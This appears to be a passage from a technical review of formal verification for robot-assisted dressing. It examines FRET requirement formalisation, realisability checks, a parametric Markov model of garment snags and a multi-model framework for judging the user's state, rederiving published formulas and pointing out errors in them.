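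The list of user errors was meant only to be long enough to explore the methods and was not presented as complete. SHARD applies its guide words systematically, but only to the steps in the flowchart. If the flowchart has no step for taking the coat off again because the wearer feels ill, SHARD will not examine that step. A model checker cannot find the omission either, because it searches only the states that the modeller included.

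### From 146 sentences to 117 formulas

Taylor and colleagues turned the hazard analysis into 146 requirements in ordinary English, which matches the total of 105 robot hazards and 41 user hazards. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, reported translating all of them into formal logic. (This is a different team from the Chakraborty and colleagues who worked on POMDP policies.)

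They used NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH, and the tool generates the formulas. One of the dressing requirements reads:

`Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped`

The work took ten weeks. An expert on robot-assisted dressing reviewed every requirement, two researchers wrote the FRETISH versions, and the dressing expert and a FRET expert checked the results. Clarifying ambiguous requirements took about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert, an average of roughly four minutes per requirement. The team did not record how many points needed clarifying or how much the answers changed the formulas.

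The researchers split some of the 146 requirements and merged others, which left 117 distinct formal requirements. The original recommendation for the hazard "User obstructs path" was to track the user, sound an alert at a boundary and provide an emergency stop. Chakraborty and colleagues turned this into three requirements. One of them, to pause and remind the user to keep still when a collision threatens, was identical to a requirement from another stage of the task, so the two count as one.

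The original hazard labels were kept throughout, which is probably the most useful result for a safety case. If a trial showed that pausing close to the user caused a new problem, an engineer could look up both hazards that the pause was meant to address.

Some meaning can still get lost when requirements are turned into formulas. One requirement was for the robot to listen for speech while it is talking, and another was for it to stop talking when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which covers what the robot does after it detects speech but not whether it is listening.

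### What the timing words mean

Most of the 117 requirements concern reactions or the order of events. "Immediately" appears in 44 and "before" in 38. Ten use "within", which needs a specific time limit. For example, a requirement to take corrective action "in a timely manner" became one to take it within 30 seconds, which could be a long time for someone whose arm is caught. Four requirements have no timing word, and FRET treats these as "eventually". A robot could satisfy such a requirement by delivering a message long after it was useful.

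Small differences in wording can also change what a requirement means. "Upon" triggers a requirement only when a condition becomes true, while "whenever" applies it for as long as the condition stays true. The tracking requirement above uses "upon", so the robot must be stationary at the moment it loses track of the person. Taken alone, the formula would permit the robot to start moving again one step later with the person still out of view. This gap would be hard to notice in the English sentence, but anyone who knows the notation can find it in the formula.

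"Immediately" means at the same timepoint as the trigger. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this does not establish that the physical robot reacts without delay. A timepoint is a step in a model, and everything within one step counts as simultaneous. A real robot needs time to process a camera image, detect that it has lost the person and brake. If this takes 0.3 seconds and the gripper is moving at 20 centimetres per second, the gripper could travel another 6 centimetres, and the stop could still count as immediate in a model with one-second steps. The safety case therefore also needs a measured stopping time. Responses to voice commands may be slower still, since the robot in the 2021 assessment had up to a second to respond to them.

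### Could any robot meet all the requirements?

Requirements that are sensible individually may be impossible to meet together. Realisability checking tests, before anyone builds the system, whether some implementation could always meet all the requirements, whatever the environment does. A state is viable if, for every permitted input, the system has a response that meets the requirements and leads to another viable state. The requirements are realisable if the system can start in a viable state.

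*From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a machine that mixes liquids. Pressing the start button must immediately open a valve if the tank is not yet full enough, and pressing the emergency button must immediately close the same valve. No controller can obey both rules if someone presses both buttons at once.

Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar conflict in the dressing requirements. Under one, the robot must confirm a command immediately whenever there is ambiguity or risk. Under two others, it must use several forms of communication before confirming if speech is incomplete or background noise is overpowering. A robot that hears an ambiguous command in a noisy room cannot do both. The researchers proposed a revised rule and ran the check again, but did not report the result.

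Other checks failed or never finished. Four groups of safety requirements were unrealisable from the first timepoint, which the researchers attribute to missing assumptions about how the system starts. Checks on two more groups timed out, and the checking software crashed on another. Three other categories of requirements had similar problems with the starting state.

If the check times out, the question remains unanswered. The calculation is hard because it has to consider every input, then a response, then every next input, and so on. If variables can take infinitely many values, no algorithm can give an answer in every case. Mavridou and colleagues reduce the work by checking requirements separately when they share no output or internal variables. Shorter requirements are easier to separate this way. One of their algorithms failed to solve a flight-control specification with nine long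 requirements within 12 hours. After they rewrote it as 79 short requirements, which fell into 38 separate groups, the same algorithm took about 16 seconds.

The dressing team checked its formulas one category at a time. Some formulas appear in more than one category, so a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement could have gone unnoticed. Even a complete check would have ignored the probabilities, because the tool replaces "with probability above 0.9" with "always". The check also concerns an ideal implementation that responds correctly to every input, so it cannot show whether a real camera can detect a collision 90% of the time.

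### How "high accuracy" became 0.9

Only ten of the 117 requirements include a probability. Nine concern communication and decision support, and the tenth concerns collision detection, which the researchers classify under the team's capabilities. None of the 42 requirements in the safety and risk mitigation category has one. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* that FRET uses a probability of at least 1 when it translates a requirement without a stated probability into probabilistic logic. A realistic model in which the robot occasionally fails to stop would therefore violate the stopping requirement, however rare the failure. An engineer could use a `P=?` query to find how often this happens, but would still need to decide what rate is acceptable. A single model usually has far fewer properties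 to check. The garment-snag model in the next section, for example, has five.

The collision requirement originally said that the robot should detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". Chakraborty and colleagues replaced this phrase with a probability of at least 0.9, based on the dressing expert's experience of laboratory experiments. FRET then generated this formula in PCTL*, an extension of PCTL that allows more complex descriptions of a run:

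`P>=1[(G (potential_robot_user_collision => (P>=0.9[collision_detected])))]`

Here `G` means "at every point in the run" and `=>` means "implies". The formula requires the robot to detect every potential collision immediately, although it appears to require detection only with probability at least 0.9. `collision_detected` is either true or false in any given state, so the inner probability can only be 1 or 0, and replacing 0.9 with 0.5 or 0.99 would not change the formula's meaning.

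Mavridou and colleagues rejected another position for the probability in a FRETISH sentence because it would produce formulas that could only evaluate to 0 or 1, but the word "immediately" has the same effect in the position they chose. Their example about detecting an obstruction on a runway avoids this problem by using "at the next timepoint". The corresponding inner part for the dressing robot would be `P>=0.9[X collision_detected]`, where `X` means "in the next state". A robot that detected a threatened collision with probability 0.95 would then pass, whereas it fails under the published formula.

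The corrected formula would still cover only part of what "accuracy" means. It limits missed collisions but not false alarms, so a detector that always reported a collision would pass.

The 0.9 requirement would also allow the robot to miss one potential collision in ten. Suppose someone uses the robot twice a day and moves into its path in one out of every five dressings. The robot could then miss a potential collision about once every 25 days and still meet the requirement. Whether this is tolerable depends on how hard the arm would hit, whether another safeguard would stop it, how frail the person is and what failure rates safety standards accept. The 0.9 came from the expert's experience, and the paper presents no injury data to support it.

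## Model-only evidence: garment snags in robot-assisted dressing

The 2021 hazard analysis of the dressing robot also led to a small probabilistic model. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when a garment snags, sets five properties for the model to meet, and derives formulas that a robot could evaluate while dressing someone. The results come from the model alone. The PRISM listing, in an appendix to a longer version of the paper, is short enough to solve by hand. Solving it confirms the published formulas but changes what some of them mean.

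### Ten states, two layers of control

The model is a parametric DTMC with ten task states, numbered 0 to 9. The modeller can leave the probabilities p2 to p10 unspecified.

| State | Situation | What happens next in the listing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dressing in progress | No snag (p9): stay in 0. Potential snag detected (p2): go to 1. Otherwise: go to 2 |
| 1 | Potential snag | Keep monitoring (p3): stay in 1. Start recovery (p4): go to 4. Otherwise: go to 2 |
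| 2 | Undetected escalation | Go to 8 |
| 3 | Dressing complete | Go to 9 |
| 4 | Choice of recovery | Ask the user (p5): go to 5. Robot alone (p6): go to 6. Otherwise: go to 8 |
| 5 | User asked to help | Help fails (p8): back to 4. Help works: go to 7 |
| 6 | Robot tries alone | Success (p7): go to 7. Failure: try again, or go to 8 at the retry limit |
| 7 | Snag resolved | Back to 0, with the movement starting again |
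| 8 | Task aborted | Go to 9 |
| 9 | Arm returns home | Stay in 9 (p10) or go back to 0 |

A counter tracks the steps of the dressing movement. When it reaches its limit, the listing moves to "dressing complete" from either state 0 or state 1, so a dressing that ends with a potential snag still counts as complete.

The model describes the upper of two control layers. The lower layer responds to sensor readings and to what the user says. If the force on the garment is too high, the robot asks the user for help through a chatbot, adjusts its path to free the garment, or aborts. If the user says that something hurts, the robot slows down step by step and aborts if necessary. The upper layer estimates how likely snags and failed recoveries are, and uses these estimates to decide whether the robot should continue. Rafiq and colleagues formally analysed only the upper layer and relied on physical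 trials for the lower one.

### The five properties

Rafiq and colleagues derived their requirements from the hazard analysis and labelled them H1 to H5. In the table, T is the time allowed for the dressing movement.

| Label | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | `P<=0.1 [ F s=8 ]` | The robot aborts with probability at most 0.1 |
| H2 | `P>=0.9 [ F s=3 ]` | Dressing is completed with probability at least 0.9 |
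| H3 | 10 × `P=? [ F s=2 ]` ≤ limit | The expected cost of undetected escalation stays within a limit |
| H4 | 10 × `P=? [ F s=7 ]` | The expected reward for resolving snags is as high as possible |
| H5 | `P>=0.95 [ F<=T s=3 ]` | Dressing is completed in time with probability at least 0.95 |

H1, H2 and H5 are about task failure. H3 comes closest to protective failure because it concerns snags that the robot should have dealt with but did not. None of the five concerns injury, and the model has no state for it. The listing moves from an undetected escalation to an abort in a single step, so it leaves out the most worrying case, in which the robot doesn't notice the snag and keeps pulling.

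H4 has a different weakness. It rewards the robot for resolving snags but not for avoiding them, so the robot earns nothing if the sleeve never catches.

### Formulas for use while dressing

A model checker may be too slow to run repeatedly while a robot is dressing someone. Rafiq and colleagues therefore used PRISM and a related tool, PARAM, to derive formulas beforehand for the probabilities of undetected escalation and of resolving a snag. During dressing, the robot only has to insert its latest estimates into these formulas and evaluate them.

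The tools derive such a formula by eliminating states one at a time. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) describes this as Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, carried out with formulas instead of numbers. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (Spel, Junges and Katoen, 2019) notes that such formulas can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The formula for resolving a snag has five parameters and is still manageable, with 21 terms in the numerator and 24 in the denominator. Solving the listing's equations by hand gives the same terms.

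The robot updates its estimates with a Bayesian rule that gives recent observations more weight. If garments keep snagging during a certain movement, the robot raises its estimate of p2 and puts the new value into the formulas. When a calculated risk crosses a threshold, the robot slows down, pulls less hard or stops. This is a sensible design, and its decisions are easy to explain afterwards because an engineer can see which estimate pushed the risk over the threshold.

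### Can one kind of recovery make up for the other?

A main finding of Rafiq and colleagues is that the two kinds of recovery can compensate for each other. Reliable help from the user keeps the probability of resolving a snag high even if the robot is bad at freeing a sleeve alone, and a capable robot can make up for a user who often cannot help. They treat a probability above 0.6 as safe and draw a safety threshold at 0.5.

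Their formula supports the first half of this claim better than the second. The table uses the values they fixed for their reward analysis (p2 = 0.9, p4 = 0.7 and p5 = 0.65) and the constants they used to generate the formula, including p6 = 0.05.

| Probability of ever resolving a snag | Robot alone never succeeds | Robot alone always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| User's help always works | 0.68 | 0.70 |
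| User's help fails 80% of the time | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| User's help always fails | 0 | 0.32 |

With reliable users, it hardly matters whether the robot can free the sleeve by itself. But if users cannot help, even a robot that always succeeds alone reaches only 0.32, because under the model's value of p6 it chooses to try alone in only 5% of its decisions. If it chose each kind of recovery half the time, the result would be 0.77 with a perfect robot and users who cannot help, and 0.62 with perfect users and a robot that always fails. The robot and the user can therefore compensate for each other's failures, but this depends on how often the robot uses each method. That choice matters more than the heatmaps suggest for people with weak arms or poor speech, who may not be able to free a sleeve or answer a chatbot.

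The number of retries also differs between the text and the formula. Rafiq and colleagues describe up to 40 steps of autonomous recovery, but the printed formula allows two. With 40, even a fairly clumsy robot would nearly always free the sleeve, at least in a model where each attempt has the same chance of success and pulling again does no harm.

A low value in this table does not necessarily mean danger. The listing restarts the task after an abort, so a run can end without a resolved snag only by completing the dressing. In the best case, these completed dressings account for all of the missing 0.30. Starting the calculation in state 4, where the robot has already detected a snag, would be a better way to measure recovery.

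### Rederiving the escalation formula

The second published formula gives the probability of ever reaching state 2, undetected escalation. Rafiq and colleagues print it as

P = (100·p3·p2 + 98·p2 − 99) / (88·p2 − 100)

It follows from the listing with p9 = 0.1, p4 = 0.88 and a dressing movement of two steps. Let e be the probability of ever reaching state 2 from the start. Then

e = (1 − p2 − p9) + p9(1 − p2 − p9) + p2(1 − p3 − p4) + p2·p4·e

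The first term covers an undetected snag on the first step, and the second covers an uneventful first step followed by an undetected snag. In the third, the robot detects a potential snag but fails to act on it. In the last, the robot detects the snag and starts recovery. Whether recovery succeeds or ends in an abort, the listing eventually returns to the start, where the probability is e again. All other sequences end in a completed dressing, after which the listing never returns to state 2.

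Inserting the two constants and solving for e gives

e = (0.99 − p2(0.98 + p3)) / (1 − 0.88·p2)

which is the published formula with the top and bottom divided by −100. Some values are:

| | p2 = 0.5 | p2 = 0.8 | p2 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3 = 0 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| p3 = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.087 |

The values fall from left to right, as Rafiq and colleagues report. They conclude that designers should prioritize detecting snags, and the formula supports this conclusion.

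However, p2 is the probability that a potential snag occurs in a given step and the robot detects it, not just the detector's accuracy. Since p9, the probability of no snag, is 0.1, snags occur in 90% of steps, and p2 = 0.9 means the robot detects all of them. The 0.52 in the table is therefore for a robot with a perfect detector. This robot still fails to act on a detected snag with probability 0.12 each time, and the many restarts give it many chances to fail.

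### The effect of p3

The values also fall from top to bottom, which the published interpretation gets wrong. Rafiq and colleagues describe p3 as the probability of continuing to monitor a potential snag without starting recovery, and place the highest risk where p2 is close to 0 and p3 is close to 1. In the preprint, they described the probability as increasing with both p2 and p3 in the numerator. In the conference version, they say only that the numerator increases, which is true, but they still place the highest risk in the same corner.

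The denominator is negative for every possible p2. The numerator is also negative wherever the model is valid, and it moves towards zero as p3 increases, so the ratio gets smaller. Spel and colleagues give the sign of the derivative as the standard test. The derivative of e with respect to p3 is −p2/(1 − 0.88·p2), which is never positive. Risk is high in the corner that the researchers marked, but only because p2 is low there. When p2 is 0, e is 0.99 for any p3.

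The robot appears to become safer when it watches a snag for longer without acting because the listing counts a potential snag still present at the end as a completed dressing. When p4 is fixed, raising p3 shifts probability from undetected escalation to further monitoring, and the movement ends after two steps. At p2 = 0.9 and p3 = 0.1, each attempt ends in a completed dressing with probability 0.19, of which 0.18 comes from attempts that end with the robot still monitoring a potential snag. Some of these may be false alarms, but the listing does not distinguish a false alarm from a sleeve that is still caught. Until this rule is changed, the formula's response to p3 mostly reflects how the listing classifies these endings.

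### Values outside the model

Jansen and colleagues require every choice of parameter values to produce proper probability distributions. In this model, p2 + p9 and p3 + p4 must therefore each be at most 1, which limits p2 to at most 0.9 and p3 to at most 0.12. Yet Rafiq and colleagues give both a range of 0 to 1 in their symbolic evaluation. Only about 11% of the pairs of values in that range are valid, and the rest give at least one transition a negative probability.

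The formula is negative in about 30% of the square. At p2 = 1 and p3 = 1 it gives −8.25. The conference version clips results to between 0 and 1, so −8.25 becomes a risk of zero. It also states that the formula is valid when 88·p2 − 100 is greater than 0, but this would require p2 to be above 1.13, and a probability cannot exceed 1. A footnote adds that outgoing probabilities are mutually exclusive or normalised, but the printed formula matches the listing without normalisation.

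Clipping cannot catch invalid inputs that give plausible answers. The paper's "safe zone", where the risk is below 0.5, is in the corner with p2 close to 1 and p3 close to 0. Along the edge where p3 is 0, the risk is still 0.52 at the highest valid p2 and drops below 0.5 only when p2 exceeds about 0.907, so that part of the safe zone exists only because the calculation uses a negative probability.

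The fixed value of p9 could cause more trouble in a working robot. If snags are rare and the robot correctly learns that p2 and p3 are both only 0.05, the printed formula still uses p9 = 0.1, so it counts the remaining 85% of steps as undetected snags and returns a risk of 0.98. If p9 were also updated, say to 0.94, the risk would be about 0.024. A robot using the printed formula would therefore report the highest risk for the garments that snag least. Keeping p9 as a symbol and checking that the inserted values are valid before using the result would fix this. The paper's parameter table makes the mistake easier to miss, because it describes p9 as the probability of an escalation failure that leads to an abort.

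### Restarts and the completion requirement

H2 requires the robot to complete the dressing with probability at least 0.9. Because the listing goes back to the start after an abort, the robot will eventually succeed with probability 1 as long as each attempt has some chance of success. H2 therefore holds even for a very unreliable robot. At p2 = 0.9 and p3 = 0.1, the modelled robot starts the dressing movement 5.3 times on average before completing it, which few people would tolerate.

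A better property, `P>=0.9 [ !(s=8) U s=3 ]`, would require completion without an abort first. With p4 = 0.88, p5 = 0.65, p6 = 0.05, p7 = 0.5 and p8 = 0.05, and two steps and two retries as before, the probability of completing the dressing without an abort is 0.41. Setting p10 to 1, so that the arm stays at home after returning there, would give H2 the same meaning. The paper's range for p10 includes 1, but the researchers used 0.8 when they generated the formulas.

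Restarts also inflate the result of the escalation formula. With these settings, the formula gives 0.087, but the probability of an undetected escalation before the first abort is 0.039. The rest comes from later attempts. Either number could be useful, but a care home asking about the risk of one dressing would probably want 0.039.

### The abort limit and the run-time trigger

With the same settings, the probability of an abort is about 0.59, above H1's limit of 0.1. Raising the success rate of recovery attempts alone would make little difference. Even if every attempt by the user or the robot succeeded, the probability would still be 0.57, because p5 and p6 add up to only 0.7 and the robot aborts in the other 30% of its decisions without trying either kind of recovery. If it always attempted a recovery and every attempt succeeded, the abort probability would fall to 0.087 and H1 would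 hold.

This is also the lowest possible abort probability at p2 = 0.9 and p3 = 0.1, because every undetected escalation leads to an abort. H1 can therefore hold only where the escalation formula gives 0.1 or less. With p9 = 0.1 and p4 = 0.88, this occurs only in a small corner of the valid range, where p2 is at least 0.88 and p3 is at least 0.097. Jansen and colleagues describe algorithms that divide a parameter range into regions where a property holds, regions where it fails and a small undecided remainder. Such a map of H1 would be more useful for a safety case than a heatmap with a threshold at 0.5.

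Rafiq and colleagues also use 0.5 in an example run-time rule, under which the robot should become more compliant or abort if the escalation risk exceeds that value. But H1 has already failed at an escalation risk of 0.11. At p2 = 0.8 and p3 = 0.1 the risk is 0.43, so the robot would carry on even though its modelled chance of aborting was at least 43%. The two numbers may have different purposes, since a designer could reasonably want a robot to intervene only when trouble is likely. In that case, the run-time check does not enforce H1, and the safety case would need another argument for it.

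### Costs and deadlines

For H3, Rafiq and colleagues multiply the probability of undetected escalation by a fixed cost of 10, because their tools could not derive formulas for costs accumulated within a time limit. This shortcut counts only the first escalation, although restarts allow several. At p2 = 0.9 and p3 = 0, it gives an expected cost of 5.2, while the expected total before the dressing is complete is 10.8. The shortcut may be unnecessary, since the *Parametric Model Checking* page of PRISM's manual lists the expected cost of reaching a target among the properties supported for parametric chains. Calculating the expected cost up to state 3 would give the full amount.

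The thresholds are also hard to reconcile. The researchers mark a cost of 0.3 or more as an alert, which corresponds to a probability of 0.03 if the cost is 10. The risk of 0.087 at p2 = 0.9 and p3 = 0.1 would then be well inside the safe zone on the probability map but in the alert zone on the cost map.

The researchers assigned H5 to simulation because it has a deadline, which the parametric engine does not support, but they report no result for it. If its time limit is the one in the listing, no robot could meet H5, because a two-step movement needs a third step to enter "dressing complete" and so has zero probability of finishing within two. Allowing a third step raises the probability to 0.19 at p2 = 0.9 and p3 = 0.1, still far below 0.95. This kind of error is easy to correct, and a `P=?` query reveals it immediately, but a simulation of a slightly different model might not.

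### Where the probabilities come from

Rafiq and colleagues describe their parameter ranges as plausible and base them on the system's design, dressing trials and earlier work. A companion study, *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025), covers the lower control layer and its physical trials, which involved simulated garment snags and user reports of discomfort. Rafiq and colleagues say the robot recovered effectively both with the user's help and on its own, but they give no success rate for either in their paper on the model.

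Success rates would provide starting values for p7 and p8, but would help little in estimating the parameters that matter most in the escalation formula. The researchers simulated the snags, so the trials cannot show how often a sleeve catches in ordinary use. The paper on the model also gives no measured rate of missed detections.

The abort probability of 0.59 and the escalation risk of 0.087 follow from illustrative settings, including a snag in nine steps out of ten, so neither is an estimate for any physical robot. The study contributes a workable method that represents hazards as states and requirements as formulas the robot can evaluate during a task. Within the valid range, the model also supports the advice to improve detection, and it shows how much depends on what the robot does after detecting a snag. Rafiq and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not fully capture the continuous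 movements of the lower control layer, and they call their analysis a "feasibility baseline". They plan to tune the parameters in simulators before moving to physical robots.

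## Model-only evidence: misreading the user's state during dressing

The garment-snag model has no state for how the user is doing, so it can't show what happens when the robot misjudges them. Calinescu and colleagues include such misjudgements in a dressing example for ULTIMATE (UniversaL stochasTIc Modelling, verificAtion and synThEsis), their framework for analysing several probabilistic models together. A monitor classifies the user as fine or not fine, and the robot then dresses them slowly or fast. As with the snag model, the evidence comes only from calculation.

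### Four models instead of one

Fetching a garment against the clock and dressing someone whose condition is hidden call for different kinds of mathematics. Existing tools check each kind of model separately, but according to Calinescu and colleagues they cannot jointly analyse models of different types that depend on one another. ULTIMATE lets a probability calculated from one model become a parameter of another. The dressing example has four models:

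| Model | Type | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Garment picking | Continuous-time Markov chain | The probability that the robot has the garment within 90 seconds |
| Monitor | DTMC | The probability of classifying the user correctly |
| Monitor's controller | DTMC | A value that the monitor's model needs, based on how well the monitor performs |
| Dressing session | POMDP | The minimum probability that the dressing fails |

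Other parameters, such as the chance that a grasp succeeds, have to come from outside the models. The framework can estimate these from data or from a combination of data and prior knowledge.

Splitting the task like this keeps each model small enough to inspect, but the models pass only single numbers to each other. Suppose the light is poor on one day in five. In good light, the robot picks the garment in time with probability 0.75 and then completes the dressing with probability 0.95. In poor light, these probabilities fall to 0.30 and 0.80. The averages are 0.66 and 0.92, which multiply to 0.607, but the true probability of completing both stages is 0.618. Here, multiplying the averages slightly underestimates the chance of success, which is a cautious error. If the two numbers were instead the failure rates of two safeguards that both stop working in the dark, multiplying them would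 dangerously underestimate the chance that both fail.

### Picking the garment within 90 seconds

A continuous-time Markov chain has rates instead of probabilities per step. If attempts end at a rate of one a minute, an attempt lasts a minute on average but may take ten seconds or three minutes. A model checker can therefore compute the probability that something happens within a given number of seconds, as in `P=? [ F<=90 "picked" ]`. With a DTMC, this is possible only if every step takes a known time.

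Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and after a failure the robot tries again with probability 0.5. When an attempt ends, the robot has the garment with probability 0.8, gives up with probability 0.1 and starts again with probability 0.1. The task as a whole therefore ends at a rate of 0.9 a minute, and the probability that it has ended after a minute and a half is

1 − e^(−0.9 × 1.5) ≈ 0.741

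Of the tasks that end, a fraction 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889, end in success, so the probability that the robot has the garment within 90 seconds is 0.741 × 0.889, or about 0.66.

The deadline takes away most of the benefit of retrying:

| Probability of a retry | Picked within 90 seconds | Picked with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

A faster arm would help more. If attempts took 30 seconds on average, the middle row's 0.66 would become 0.83.

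The result also depends on the continuous-time chain's assumption that the time spent in a state is memoryless. Under this assumption, an attempt that has already lasted a minute is no closer to finishing than one that has just begun. Robot arms are more regular than that. If every attempt took exactly 60 seconds, only the first could finish within 90 seconds, and the probability of success would be 0.8 whatever the retry rule. A modeller can approximate a more regular arm by splitting each attempt into stages, such as finding, reaching, gripping and lifting. With four stages averaging 15 seconds each, the probability is 0.70. The average attempt lasts a minute in all three versions, so an engineer who has recorded only the average cannot tell which probability is right.

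### Why the monitor's result has to be doubled

The monitor's model first draws the user's state at random, fine or not fine with probability 0.5 each, and then models the classification. One of its results, `pOkCorrect`, is the joint probability that the user is fine and the monitor classifies them correctly. If the monitor classifies about 95% of fine users correctly, `pOkCorrect` is about 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

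The dressing model needs a different number. Its user is already in one state or the other, and it needs the probability of a "fine" reading given that the user is fine. This is a conditional probability, which equals the joint probability divided by the probability of the state:

0.475 / 0.5 = 0.95

Dividing by 0.5 is the same as doubling, so the POMDP uses twice `pOkCorrect`.

Forgetting the factor would understate the monitor's accuracy and could also reverse the meaning of its readings. Suppose the monitor also correctly classifies 90% of users who are not fine, which gives a joint probability of 0.45. If the POMDP used 0.475 and 0.45 as accuracies, the probability of a "not fine" reading would be 52.5% for fine users and 45% for the others. A "not fine" reading would then be weak evidence that the user was fine.

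The factor of two is correct only while the draw is even. If an engineer changed the monitor's model so that 90% of users were fine, to match a particular care home, the joint probability would be 0.855 and doubling it would give 1.71, which is obviously wrong because a probability cannot exceed 1. With 40% of users fine, however, doubling would give 0.76, and the error would be easy to miss because that is a plausible accuracy. It would be safer to name the probability of the draw and divide by it, so that a change to one model carries over to the other.

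An even draw is otherwise reasonable. The two conditional accuracies do not depend on how many users are fine, so the POMDP can combine them with any proportion of fine users.

### A monitor and a controller that need each other's results

The controller's model uses the monitor's F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's performance. It is calculated from true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

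F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Because the score is a ratio, the joint probabilities can go into it without any doubling. But unlike the conditional accuracies, it changes with the proportion of users who are fine. It also depends on which state counts as "positive". For a monitor with accuracies of 95% and 90%, the scores are:

| | Half of users are fine | 90% of users are fine |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for recognising "fine" | 0.93 | 0.97 |
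| F1 for recognising "not fine" | 0.92 | 0.77 |

A controller that relied on the score from an even draw could therefore overestimate the reliability of the readings that matter most. The 0.92 does not show that, as in the earlier classifier example, a third of the "not fine" readings are false alarms when nine users in ten are fine.

The controller's behaviour depends on the monitor's performance, which in turn depends on the controller, so neither model can be checked first. When dependencies run in only one direction, the framework can check the models in order, ending with the dressing session. For a loop like this one, it needs a formula for each shared probability in terms of the others, and it solves these formulas as simultaneous equations. Parametric model checking can supply such formulas for DTMCs.

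A simplified loop with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Let x be the probability that the monitor gives a correct reading. The controller chooses careful camera settings if the last two readings were both correct, which for simplicity has probability x². Careful settings always give a correct reading. Quick settings give one only 37.5% of the time, because many of the images are unusable. Then

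x = x² + 0.375(1 − x²)

This equation has two solutions, x = 0.6 and x = 1, and both are possible probabilities. A monitor that has never been wrong keeps its careful settings, so it continues to make no mistakes. For any other monitor, the probability moves towards 0.6. Starting from quick settings, it rises from 0.375 to 0.46, 0.51 and 0.54, approaching 0.6 without passing it. A tool that returned 1 would have solved the equation correctly, but the dressing model would then contain a perfect monitor, which no real robot could have.

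The framework's correctness theorem guarantees the result on condition that, where the equations have several solutions, the analysis uses the relevant one. This is reasonable for a theorem, since the equations alone do not determine how the system started. But whoever writes the safety case has to check whether other solutions exist and explain why the chosen one describes the robot. Solutions below 0 or above 1 are easy to rule out, but choosing between 0.6 and 1 requires knowledge of the system, or at least a simulation of its first few readings.

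### The published failure plot

The model of the dressing session combines the results. The robot cannot observe the user's condition directly but gets a reading of it from the monitor, and it can dress the user slowly or fast. The property is the minimum probability of failure over all policies. "Failure" means that the robot does not finish dressing the user, and the model has no state for injury.

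Calinescu and colleagues plot this probability against `pRetry`, the probability of trying again after a failed pick, for different values of `pOk`, the probability that the user is fine.

The preprint gives no numbers for how often slow and fast dressing succeed, so the following values are invented:

| Probability of finishing | User is fine | User is not fine |
|---|---|---|
| Slow dressing | 0.95 | 0.70 |
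| Fast dressing | 0.90 | 0.40 |

With these values and the picking chain above, the minimum probability of failure is:

| | `pRetry` = 0 | `pRetry` = 0.5 | `pRetry` = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pOk` = 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| `pOk` = 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| `pOk` = 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Failure becomes less likely as the robot retries more often and as more users are fine. Most failures happen at the picking stage, where the arm needs a minute per attempt and the limit is 90 seconds. With `pOk` = 0.9 and `pRetry` = 0.5, the robot fails to get the garment in time in 34% of sessions and fails later, during dressing, in only 5%.

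The nine numbers would be the same whether the monitor's readings were perfect or random, yet the three rows clearly differ. Differences between the curves in a plot like this therefore do not show that recognising the user's condition makes the robot more reliable. They may show only that people who are fine are easier to dress.

### When the best policy ignores the monitor

The monitor drops out because slow dressing is the better choice in both columns of the invented values. Suppose the robot already has the garment and the user is fine 90% of the time. A robot that always dresses slowly fails with probability

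0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075

The obvious way to use the monitor would be to dress fast after a "fine" reading and slowly after a "not fine" reading. With the 95% and 90% accurate classifier from the earlier example, the results are:

| Policy | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Always slow | 7.5% |
| Fast or slow, following a perfect monitor | 12.0% |
| Fast or slow, following the 95% and 90% accurate monitor | 12.1% |
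| Always fast | 15.0% |

The policy with the minimum failure probability always dresses slowly, so the monitor's errors have no effect on it, and even a perfect monitor would not lower that probability. With only one reading and one decision, this is easy to see without the grid of beliefs that Norman and colleagues use for larger problems.

The errors don't much change the number of failures when the robot follows the monitor either, because they partly cancel out. In 1,000 sessions, the monitor misreads 45 fine users as not fine. The robot dresses them slowly, which prevents about 2.3 failures. The monitor also misreads 10 users who are not fine as fine, and dressing them fast causes 3 more failures. Together, the 55 errors add less than one failure. The monitor misses one in ten of the users who are not fine, but it would look nearly perfect if judged by this number.

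### When the monitor's errors count

The monitor can become useful if slow dressing is penalised for the extra time it takes. Suppose an unfinished dressing takes 20 minutes of a carer's time, and slow dressing takes two minutes longer than fast dressing. Always dressing slowly then adds an average of 3.5 minutes per session, and always dressing fast adds 3.0. Following the monitor adds 2.69 minutes, compared with 2.60 for a perfect monitor, so mispredictions now account for about five seconds per session.

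The monitor's readings affect the best policy only if slow dressing takes between about 1.1 and 4.3 minutes longer than fast dressing. If the difference is smaller, the robot should always dress the person slowly, and if it is larger, the robot should always dress them fast. A time limit on the session can also affect whether the readings matter if slow dressing often overruns it.

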